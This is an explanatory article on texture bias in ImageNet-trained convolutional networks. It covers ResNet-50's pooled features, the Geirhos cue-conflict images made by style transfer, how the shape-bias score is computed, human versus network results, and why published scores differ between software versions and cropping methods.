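# Texture bias in ImageNet-trained convolutional networks: the cue-conflict test and the evidence from pooled features

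## What are pooled features, and what is a preference for texture?

Texture bias is the tendency of an image classifier to rely on an object's surface pattern (fur, bark, elephant skin) rather than its outline when the two indicate different classes. The term comes from research on convolutional neural networks, a type of image-recognition program, especially those trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested such networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The networks mostly output the texture class, while people mostly named the shape.

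In this literature, "preference" and "bias" describe a pattern in the numbers a network computes and don't imply that the network wants anything. One step before the output class, the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers called the pooled features. A simple linear formula then uses this list to compute a score for every class. A preference for texture could already be present in the pooled features, or it could come from the formula. This difference matters in practice because engineers often discard the formula and reuse the pooled features for other tasks.

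### From a photograph to 1,000 scores

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50 as one of a family of very deep networks, and much of the work on texture bias uses it. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each convolutional layer computes a set of weighted sums, called channels, at every position of a grid. Each sum covers a small neighbourhood of the grid below, and its weights are the same at every position. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

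ResNet-50 has 50 layers with learned weights: one initial convolution, 16 blocks of three convolutions each, and a final classifier. Each block adds its input to its output, which makes a network this deep easier to train. In later blocks, the grid is coarser and the list of numbers at each position is longer.

| Stage | Grid | Numbers per position |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
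| Blocks 1–3 | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| Blocks 14–16 (pre-pool features) | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |
| Average over positions (pooled features) | none | 2,048 |
| Final classifier | none | 1,000 scores |

So the last convolutional output, the pre-pool features, consists of 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers, about 100,000 numbers in all. Averaging over the 49 positions leaves 2,048. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of channel $k$ at grid position $(x,y)$. The pooled feature for that channel is

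$$F_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y).$$

The final classifier holds a weight $w_k^c$ for each channel $k$ and class $c$, plus a constant $b_c$ for each class. The score of class $c$ is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c F_k.$$

Put the first formula into the second and change the order of the sums:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y}\Big(b_c + \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the score the classifier would give a single position from that position's vector alone. Averaging the features and then scoring them therefore gives the same result as scoring all 49 positions and then averaging the scores. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used this identity to map which image regions raise the score of a class. The paper uses sums where ResNet-50 uses averages and sets the constant to zero, but neither difference affects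 the argument. A final function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It is not linear, so the identity holds only for the scores, but it doesn't change their ranking, so the top class stays the same.

No step after the last convolution can make the evidence at one position depend on the evidence at another. If ResNet-50 combines an ear, a back and a tail into a cat, it must do so in the convolutional layers, before the average.

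### What the average throws away

Shuffling the 49 vectors does not change the pooled features. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed this kind of averaging partly because it "sums out the spatial information", so the output depends less on where the object is in the frame. Averaging also discards how each channel's values were spread across positions. A channel with the value 49 at one position and zero elsewhere gives the same pooled feature as a channel with the value 1 everywhere.

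Pooled features can hold information about shape because each position can depend on more of the photograph than its own tile. If each position depended only on its own tile, pooling would lose the shape, which is a matter of where things are. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks with roughly this restriction. They point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

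ResNet-50 has no such restriction. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated the receptive fields of many networks. A receptive field is the region of the input that can affect one position of the output. ResNet-50's is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. By their formulas, even the corner positions of the 7 by 7 grid can depend on every pixel. A single channel at a single position could in principle respond to a whole outline, and the average would include that response. Shuffling the vectors therefore differs from cutting up the photograph and shuffling the pieces, which changes the vectors themselves.

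Although each position can draw on its whole receptive field, it draws mainly on the centre, because pixels there reach the output along many more paths than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. In a residual network that they trained to label street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but the region with noticeable influence was only about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it. If a similar ratio held for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each position would depend mainly on a region about 140 pixels wide. That is a guess from a different task, but it suggests a middle case in which each vector summarises a large piece of the object, weighted towards one spot, and averaging the vectors discards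 how the pieces were laid out.

### AlexNet ends differently

Many of the same experiments also use AlexNet, an older network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper). AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, and it does not average over positions. The first fully connected layer takes the entire last grid as one long list and learns a separate weight for every channel at every position, so it can weight an ear at the top left differently from an ear at the bottom right.

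"Penultimate layer" therefore means different things in the two networks. In ResNet-50 it is a plain average of convolutional output. In AlexNet it is the output of the second fully connected layer, after two further rounds of learned weights and nonlinear steps, and the exchange of averaging and scoring does not apply to it. A finding about AlexNet's penultimate layer may not hold for pooled features, even where the main results look similar.

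Zhou and colleagues replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with one new convolution followed by an average. The share of validation images that the network got wrong on its first guess rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two more convolutional layers before the average reduced it to 44.9%. Convolutions can apparently do most of what the fully connected layers did, which fits the point that a network with averaging has to combine features early.

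### Shape and texture

Geirhos and colleagues define a silhouette as an object's two-dimensional bounding contour. They define shape more broadly, as the set of contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette, such as the line where a cat's foreleg crosses its chest. Texture is an image, or a region of one, with spatially stationary statistics, which roughly means that a window moved across it would show the same mixture of edges, colours and spots wherever it stopped.

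Fur and elephant skin easily meet this definition. A single bottle does not, because its neck differs from its base, but a photograph of many bottles side by side does if the window is large enough to take in several of them. Geirhos and colleagues accept such a picture as a "bottle texture" and, borrowing a phrase, describe the change as "things" becoming "stuff". The choice is reasonable, since a car or a clock has no covering like fur, but it makes the word "texture" cover more than surface. A network that classifies a bottle texture as "bottle" may be responding to the repeated outline of a small bottle. For man-made objects, the contrast between texture and shape is therefore partly a contrast between small and large shapes.

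Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave the idea of stationary statistics a precise form. They took the channels of a trained network and computed, for each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer, the sum over all positions $m$ of the product of their values:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}.$$

The resulting table, called the Gram matrix, records which channels tend to be active together but not where in the image they are active. Researchers still describe textures this way. For example, *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) compares the Gram matrices of several networks.

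Pooled features closely resemble the Gram matrix. Both are sums over positions, so shuffling the positions changes neither. Pooled features sum each channel separately, while the Gram matrix sums products of channels. In form, then, pooled features look like a kind of texture description. What they actually describe depends on what the 49 vectors contain, and because each vector can depend on most of the image, finding out requires experiments as well as algebra.

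### Two views in 2018

In the 2010s, the common account of convolutional networks was that early layers detect edges, middle layers assemble them into parts such as wheels, and late layers assemble parts into objects. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis. It had experimental support. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained only on natural photographs become sensitive to small differences in shape and account for human shape judgments on several standard sets of stimuli. According to the summary in *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* (2021), one of those networks, GoogLeNet, also sorted silhouettes into categories much as people do. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, reported that ImageNet-trained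 models grouped objects by shape rather than by colour, though the strength of the effect varied greatly between copies of the same network with different random starting points. This last result supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because it compares shape with colour rather than with texture.

The rival view, the texture hypothesis, is that local texture matters more to these networks than global shape. According to Geirhos and colleagues, Gatys and colleagues had found that a linear classifier given only Gram matrices recognised ImageNet objects almost as well as the original network. Brendel and Bethge instead scrambled photographs into texture versions, which destroys the object's layout, and tested the network VGG-16 on them. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people find the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise than the originals. The test is partly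 circular, because the scrambling method works by matching the Gram statistics of a network's own hidden layers. Brendel and Bethge also say that the method fails for ResNets, for reasons not fully understood, so the result is shown only for VGG-16.

In the same year as the cue-conflict test, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) concluded that networks encode local shape, such as short edge segments and how they meet, but are not sensitive to how the pieces fit together as a whole. This complicates the choice between texture and shape, because a corner or a curve is hardly texture in the everyday sense, but it is not the shape of an object either.

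None of this evidence settles which hypothesis is right. The silhouette results show that shape can be enough for classification without texture, and the scrambled photographs show that texture can be enough without shape. In ordinary photographs, both cues are present and indicate the same class, so high accuracy is compatible with either hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures in which shape and texture indicate different classes.

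### Four questions that are easy to run together

Even with such pictures to hand, "does the network prefer texture?" can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different measurement.

- Which cue wins in a conflict? The experimenter presents cue-conflict images and counts how often the output class matches the shape and how often the texture.
- Which cue can be decoded? The experimenter freezes the network, trains a new linear classifier (a linear probe) on its features, and measures how accurately the probe recovers the shape class or the texture class.
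- Which cue governs similarity? The experimenter checks whether the features of an image lie closer to those of an image with the same shape or to those of an image with the same texture.
- Which cue does the network rely on in ordinary images? The experimenter removes one cue from normal photographs and measures the loss of accuracy.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) explicitly distinguished between the information that can be decoded from a network's hidden layers and the information the network uses to classify. A network can classify by texture while its hidden layers still represent shape.

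A made-up example with two numbers shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a network's features are a shape number, +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant, and a texture number, +10 for cat fur and −10 for elephant skin. The classifier adds the two and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. A cat with elephant skin gets 1 − 10 = −9, so the output is "elephant", and the classifier follows texture in every such conflict. A probe can still decode the shape without error by reading the first number. Similarity follows texture, since the cat with elephant skin is at a distance of 2 from an ordinary elephant and 20 from an ordinary cat. If the texture is erased from an ordinary cat photograph, so that the second number becomes zero, the total is +1 and the output is still "cat". Accuracy does not drop, so by the test of reliance this network does not need texture.

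If the features stay the same but the classifier multiplies the shape number by 20 before adding, the cat with elephant skin scores 20 − 10 = +10, and the classifier chooses the shape class in every conflict. The distances between images and the accuracy of the probe don't change. Counting output classes on cue-conflict images is therefore not enough to determine whether the features or the final classifier produced the preference.

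## How were the cue-conflict images made, and how is the preference scored?

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to combine the shape from one photograph with the texture from another. They gave the same pictures to people and to four ImageNet-trained networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Both the people and the networks had to assign each picture to one of 16 everyday categories.

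### The source photographs

Five of the categories are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five are vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck), and the other six are bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues chose them for *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), which compared people and networks on distorted photographs. ImageNet's own classes are too fine for such a comparison. They include over a hundred breeds of dog, while a person who sees a German shepherd will usually just call it a dog. So the researchers took everyday categories from MS COCO, another image collection, and found the ImageNet classes that belong to each using WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. They kept 16 categories that were unambiguous and had enough images. Together these cover 227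 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 colour photographs for the shapes, ten per category. Each shows a single object on a white background, because style transfer gives better results when the photograph contains nothing else. They also collected 48 photographs for the textures, three per category. The animal textures are typically close-ups of skin or fur, and the man-made ones typically show many objects crowded together. Most of the photographs came from a Google image search for the category name plus "white background" or "texture". Where the search found too little, they used ImageNet validation photographs and whitened the background by hand if necessary.

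Geirhos and colleagues also replaced any source image that at least one of the four networks misclassified. So when a network outputs "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin, the reason cannot be that it failed on the original cat photograph. This rule is stricter about texture than about shape. A texture photograph contains little besides texture, so a correct answer shows that this texture is enough for the network. But a network could use the fur as well as the outline to classify an object photograph, so a correct answer there doesn't show that the outline alone would be enough.

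### Style transfer

Gatys and colleagues, who had earlier described textures by their Gram matrices, introduced style transfer in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) to repaint a photograph in the style of a painting. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make the cue-conflict images, replacing the painting with a photograph of a texture.

The method needs a convolutional network that someone has already trained. Its weights stay fixed throughout. Call the object photograph $p$, the texture photograph $a$ and the new image $x$. At layer $l$ the network has $N_l$ channels and $M_l$ positions. Write $F^l_{im}$ for the value of channel $i$ at position $m$ when the input is $x$, and $P^l_{im}$ for the same value when the input is $p$. The content loss measures how far the new image is from the object photograph. In the notation of *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale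 Classification of Artistic Style* (2016), slightly adapted, it is

$$L_{\text{content}} = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l M_l}\sum_{i,m}\big(F^l_{im}-P^l_{im}\big)^2.$$

The style loss measures how far the new image is from the texture photograph, but it compares only Gram matrices. With $G^l$ for the Gram matrix of $x$ and $A^l$ for that of $a$,

$$L_{\text{style}} = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l^2 M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij}\big)^2.$$

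Each loss has its own set of layers to sum over. The constants in front vary from one write-up to the next, which only changes how much each layer counts. The quantity to minimise is a weighted total,

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}.$$

The content loss preserves shape and the style loss does not, because moving an edge adds to the content loss but may not change the style loss. For example, a channel with three positions might have the values 2, 0, 0 in one image and 0, 0, 2 in another, as if the same edge had moved from left to right. The content loss compares the images position by position and finds a squared difference of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, before any constants. The style loss compares their Gram matrices. With one channel, the Gram matrix has a single entry, the sum of the squared values, which is 4 for both images, so the style loss is zero.

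The new image starts as white noise. The program works out how the total loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, adjusts all the pixels to reduce the loss, and repeats. According to *Improving Style Transfer with Calibrated Metrics* (2019), Gatys and colleagues used the L-BFGS optimiser to do this. They computed the content loss at the second layer in the fourth of the network's five groups of layers, and the style loss at the first layer of every group.

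Because the content loss ignores the early layers, the fine detail of the cat's fur can change as long as the late layer still gives much the same values at each position. The style loss extends one group deeper than the content loss, to a depth where a channel can respond to a sizeable piece of an image. This is probably why small bottles or clock faces remain recognisable when the "texture" image shows many such objects. The two losses conflict, since an exact copy of the cat photograph would not match the texture image's Gram matrices. The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

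The style loss doesn't tie the texture to the object, so in the finished pictures elephant skin spreads over the white background as well as the cat. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, object to the test partly for this reason. Hermann and colleagues worry that the pictures are not independent of the networks under test, because the method relies on an ImageNet-trained network.

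As a check on style transfer, Geirhos and colleagues also made a second set of images much more simply, by cutting texture photographs to the silhouette of an object and leaving the rest of the picture white. The main results and most later studies use the style-transfer set.

### From 7,680 possible pictures to 1,200 scored ones

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to combine 160 object photographs with 48 textures. All 7,680 possible combinations would have been too many to show one person in a sitting, so they made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category (16 × 16), 1,280 in total. Each category provides the shape in 80 images and the texture in 80.

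In 16 of the 256 pairings the two categories are the same, as when a bicycle photograph takes on a bicycle texture. Those 80 images contain no conflict, so they don't count toward the score. This is why some papers describe the set as 1,280 images and others as 1,200. The copy that TensorFlow distributes has all 1,280, so anyone using it has to remove those 80 before computing a score.

The 1,200 scored pictures reuse the same photographs, so they are not independent tests. On average, each object photograph supplies the shape for 7.5 pictures, and each texture photograph supplies the texture for 25. If one photograph of elephant skin were unusually easy for the networks, it would affect about 25 pictures. Geirhos and colleagues drew the photographs at random within each category and tried to avoid repeats, but as Tartaglini and colleagues point out, some shapes and textures still appear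 more often than others. The sample for any single category is also small. For example, all the bear fur textures come from three photographs.

### What people did

Ten people, aged 20 to 29, each saw all 1,280 images. They sat in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest, 107 cm from the screen. Each image was a little under 6 cm wide on the screen.

Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to hold the participant's gaze, followed by the picture for 200 milliseconds and a patch of noise for another 200. Then 16 icons appeared in a 4 by 4 grid for 1.5 seconds, and the participant clicked on one. The main text gives 300 milliseconds for the picture and the appendix gives 200, but only 200 fits the 2.2-second total. The session took 47 minutes, and participants could take a short break after every 256 trials.

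The short display and the noise are meant to make the comparison fair. The four networks are feedforward, meaning they compute scores from pixels in a single pass. The human visual system also has connections from later stages back to earlier ones, and with more time these can change how a person sees a picture. Showing noise straight after the picture interrupts that process as far as an experiment can, but doesn't stop it entirely, so the human answers at best approximate a single pass.

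The instructions did not mention shape or texture. They asked participants to "click on the object category that you see in the presented image", to guess if unsure, and to treat no answer as right or wrong. In other experiments in the series, participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, but here there was no correct answer to reward, so everyone received the ordinary hourly pay or course credit. Each person first did 320 practice trials and heard a beep after every mistake. The practice images were natural photographs, in which shape and texture agree, so the beeps could not have taught anyone to favour one over the other. The icons were less neutral, because they are pictograms that show an object's outline with hardly any surface.

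Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. One group had to ignore the texture and click on the shape, and the other had to do the opposite. These controls test whether people given the neutral instructions were guessing what the experimenters wanted.

Participants could change their answer until the icons disappeared, and the last click counted. A trial could also end without a click. This experiment copied its procedure from experiments on distorted photographs, in which about 2% of trials had no click and Geirhos and colleagues counted those trials as wrong.

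Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) reused the human data in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, which compared people with 52 models. They also put the data into modelvshuman, a public toolbox that can run the same test on any new network. Anyone who uses the toolbox to compare a newer model's shape bias with "human" shape bias is therefore comparing it with these ten people.

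### How 1,000 probabilities become one of 16 answers

A network trained on ImageNet has outputs for 1,000 specific classes, such as tabby cat and Siamese cat, rather than for the 16 broader categories used in the test. The usual procedure ignores the 773 classes that belong to none of the 16 categories, combines the probabilities of the classes within each category, and takes the category with the highest result as the network's answer. This restricts the network to the same 16 choices as the human participants, even when its most probable class is outside them.

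Geirhos and colleagues report ResNet-50's output for the cat with elephant skin. The network assigned 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan. No category contains lemurs, so the 26.4% is not counted. The cat classes together have at most the remaining 0.1%, and the answer is "elephant".

Studies differ in whether they add or average the probabilities. Hermann and colleagues add them, as did the study of distorted photographs that introduced the 16 categories. Tartaglini and colleagues describe the cue-conflict procedure as averaging, and the 2021 comparison also averages. The original cue-conflict paper mentions only a mapping through WordNet.

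When one class dominates, as in the elephant example, both rules give the same answer. They can disagree when a network spreads its probability over many classes. Suppose "dog" has 110 classes with 0.3% each, and "elephant" has two with 10% each. Summing the probabilities gives "dog" (33% against 20%), while averaging them gives "elephant" (10% against 0.3%).

The average has a good argument behind it. ImageNet has roughly the same number of training photographs for every class, so dogs are about 55 times as common in this example as elephants, and the network's probabilities reflect that. In the test the 16 categories are equally common. Let $n_k$ be the number of classes in category $k$. To correct a probability for a change in how common the categories are, one divides it by the old frequency and multiplies by the new one. The old frequency of category $k$ is proportional to $n_k$ and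 the new one is the same for all, which leaves

$$\text{score}_k \propto \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{c\,\in\,k} p_c,$$

the average. The sum keeps ImageNet's abundance of dogs and gives an advantage to any category with many classes. Since that advantage applies whether the dog is the shape or the texture, it should partly cancel over the whole set. Still, a difference of a point or two between scores from different papers may come from nothing more than this choice.

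### The shape-bias score

Each of the 1,200 answers now falls into one of three groups. It names the shape category (a shape match), the texture category (a texture match) or one of the other 14. With $S$ and $T$ for the shares of shape and texture matches,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{S}{S+T}.$$

A ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained in the standard way named the shape in 11.7% of the pictures and the texture in 48.4%, so its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. About 140 answers named the shape, 581 the texture and 479 neither. Those 479 pictures, about 40% of the set, don't affect the score. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the pictures seemed hard to recognise for people and networks alike, and their charts show the share of usable answers next to the bias.

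By convention, a network that scores below 50% is called texture-biased. A network can score 50% while ignoring the picture. If it picks a category at random, it names the shape and the texture once in 16 times each, so it scores 50% on average. If it answers "bottle" every time, it scores exactly 50%, because 75 of the scored pictures have a bottle's shape and 75 have a bottle's texture. Something close to this happened in the study of distorted photographs, where ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for nearly everything once the noise was strong enough.

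Guesses therefore move a score towards 50%. The effect on the example is modest. If all 479 "neither" answers came from guessing evenly among the 16 categories, that guessing would also have added about 2.9 percentage points to each of the shape and texture match rates. Without those chance matches, the shape bias would be about 16% instead of 19.5%.

A larger difficulty is that the score depends only on the ratio of $S$ to $T$, so halving both leaves it unchanged. This effect can be seen in the results of Hermann and colleagues, who report both match rates for networks trained on ImageNet photographs in different ways. In the table, "labels" means ordinary training on class names. An "exemplar" network learned to give similar features to altered copies of the same photograph, and a "rotation" network learned to tell how far a photograph had been rotated. Since the last two kinds of training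 involve no class names, Hermann and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of every network and trained new final layers on the ImageNet classes.

| Network and training | Shape matches | Texture matches | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, labels | 17.5% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 29.8% |
| AlexNet, exemplar | 12.6% | 29.5% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
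| ResNet-50, rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

The two AlexNets have practically the same shape bias, but the one with ordinary training named one of the two cues in 59% of the pictures, while the exemplar network did so in only 42%. The ordinarily trained network named the shape correctly nearly five percentage points more often.

In the two ResNets, the score changed much more than the recognition of shape did. Rotation training raised the shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%, but the share of shape matches rose by only 0.7 percentage points. The share of texture matches fell by 18.4 points, and almost all of those answers went to categories that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

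## What did ImageNet-trained networks and people answer?

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 17.2% to 42.9% for the four networks. Geirhos and colleagues also ran five simpler tests in which shape and texture did not conflict, and the results explain why they needed the cue-conflict test.

### Tests without a conflict

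Four of the tests each used one version of the 160 object photographs, either in colour, in greyscale, as black silhouettes on white, or as line drawings produced by an edge detector. The fifth used the 48 texture photographs. Five people took each of the colour, greyscale and texture tests, and ten took each of the silhouette and line-drawing tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Geirhos and colleagues report. Guessing would give about 6%.

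| Images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Greyscale | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Line drawings | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Textures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The researchers had replaced every photograph that a network got wrong, so the networks' perfect scores on colour photographs and textures are not findings. But it is a finding that removing colour lowered their scores by at most three points.

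The networks did badly on the silhouettes and drawings, which contain shape and almost no texture. This could be because they rely on texture, but it could also be because they had trained only on photographs. The networks tend to fail on any kind of image that differs a lot from their training images, whichever cue is missing, and Geirhos and colleagues name this as a confound.

The networks probably made some of their errors because the images were unfamiliar. A line drawing has roughly the same outline as a silhouette, plus contours inside it. People did better on line drawings than on silhouettes, but all four networks did worse, and ResNet-50 went from the best of the four to the worst. Both kinds of image lack texture, so its absence alone doesn't explain the drop.

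People and networks also failed on different drawings. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people with sixteen ImageNet-trained networks image by image. If two observers are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, they will both be right or both be wrong by luck on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

of the images. For a person at 87% and ResNet-50 at 18%, that is about 26%. The measure of consistency is the agreement beyond luck, as a fraction of the most there could be:

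$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$\kappa$ between people and networks was close to zero on the drawings, and it was higher between two networks than between two people. So the networks were not simply worse at what people do. These results don't show whether the networks had trouble because the drawings lacked texture or just because the networks had no experience of drawings.

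### The cue-conflict result

Geirhos and colleagues treat the cue-conflict test as decisive because style transfer keeps the images closer to natural photographs. In 12,000 trials where shape and texture conflicted, the ten participants had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

These averages cover 16 categories, and Geirhos and colleagues also plot each shape category separately. The separate scores need caution because each category has only 75 conflict images, and ResNet-50's answer matches the shape or the texture in about 50 of them. If the true score were 22%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about six percentage points, and reusing the same source photographs makes it larger. Some differences between categories are real, though. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*,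 found that people and networks recognised a few of the texture categories easily and consistently struggled with others.

Many of the networks' answers matched neither cue. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that a standard ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 22.3% matched one of the two cues in 67.3% of the images, so it matched neither in about a third. Hermann and colleagues trained networks with the usual random crops, and their VGG-16 matched neither cue in 32% of the images and their AlexNet in 42%.

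In an online survey, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to label both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. The participants got the shape right in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. As a rough estimate, if the ten people in the original experiment also named the shape in 78% of the images, then with a shape bias of 95.9% they would have named the texture in about 3% and neither cue in about 19%.

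### Did the instructions or the icons produce the human result?

The control group told to name the shape gave almost the same answers as the group given neutral instructions, and their median response times were nearly identical (827 and 828 milliseconds). People therefore seem to go by shape without being told to.

The group that had to name the texture was slower, at 942 milliseconds, and still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape. Hermann and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found that this group named the texture correctly in 14.2% of cases, not far above the 6% expected from guessing. They count this low accuracy among the weaknesses of the images.

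Both explanations are probably partly right. People knew the textures, since they named 90% of the texture photographs correctly when these were shown alone. Kim and colleagues' participants could name the shape as well, so they didn't have to suppress it, and they named 42% of the textures correctly. This suggests that shape does interfere with naming the texture, although the two procedures also differ in other respects. But 42% is less than half of 90%, and Kim and colleagues' participants often disagreed with one another about the texture, so style transfer seems to leave many textures hard for people to recognize. Someone who can make out only the shape isn't choosing it over the texture, so 95.9% probably overstates how strongly people prefer shape when both cues are clear.

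Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object to the outline icons on the response screen. A person who was unsure might have picked the icon that resembled the outline in the picture. The instruction control can't rule this out, because those participants used the same icons. In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names and added a "not clear" button, but they did not show cue-conflict images, so the size of the effect is unknown. The icons may have raised the human score somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 50 points between people and the highest-scoring network.

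### Other images and other networks

For the control set of texture-filled silhouettes, Geirhos and colleagues rotated each of the 48 textures by ten different angles to make 480 textures, and showed 160 pictures to each of 32 people. People still favoured shape, while the networks still favoured texture, but less strongly.

The effect may be weaker because the texture no longer covers the background, which later experiments examine separately, or because the contours inside the object are gone. Geirhos and colleagues consider these results much harder to interpret than the main ones, because the filled silhouettes don't separate shape from texture as clearly. Still, the control shows that the difference between people and networks is not entirely due to style transfer.

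Geirhos and colleagues also found the texture preference in three networks beyond the original four: the very deep ResNet-152, the very wide DenseNet-121 and the very compact SqueezeNet. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of labelled photographs, had a texture bias similar to that of a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, so the cause is not peculiar to ImageNet's photographs or list of classes. The preference does depend on training, since a ResNet-50 trained on a stylised version of ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%.

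In 2026 Kim and colleagues measured 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 of them had a shape bias between 5% and 29%. The exception was InceptionV3, at 50.4%, which means it had almost no preference between shape and texture. This result is odd because Hermann and colleagues had found a shape bias of 23.1% for Inception-ResNet v2, a network of related design.

### Why AlexNet's score fell from 42.9% to 25.3%

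After publication, Geirhos and colleagues reported new scores for three of the networks. AlexNet's score fell from 42.9% to 25.3% and VGG-16's from 17.2% to 9.2%, while ResNet-50's stayed at 22.1%.

The new scores came from the same images but different copies of some networks. In the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues used AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 with weights downloaded for Caffe, an older software library. The new scores came from versions in PyTorch, another library, whose weights come from separate training runs. ResNet-50 was already a PyTorch network in the original paper, so its unchanged score doesn't show that it is more stable than the others.

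| Shape bias | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, original paper | 42.9% (Caffe) | 17.2% (Caffe) | 22.1% (PyTorch) |
| Geirhos and colleagues, later, PyTorch | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.1% |
| Hermann and colleagues, PyTorch's own weights | 26.9% | 10.0% | 22.1% |
| Hermann and colleagues, newly trained, random crops | 28.2% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Hermann and colleagues, newly trained, centre crops | 37.5% | 15.8% | 28.4% |
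| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 26.4% | 11.3% | 22.2% |

Random cropping is the likely reason, judging by the last two rows by Hermann and colleagues. The standard PyTorch recipe trains on random crops that can be as small as 8% of the photograph, and a crop that small often shows an animal's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues trained on centre crops instead, the shape bias rose in all three networks, and for AlexNet and VGG-16 it returned most of the way to the Caffe scores.

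The original 2012 AlexNet was trained on 224-pixel squares cut from 256-pixel images, so every crop kept about three quarters of the picture. If the Caffe copies were trained similarly, cropping explains most of the drop. This is an inference, since nobody in these studies retrained the Caffe versions with only the crops changed, and other training details could have contributed.

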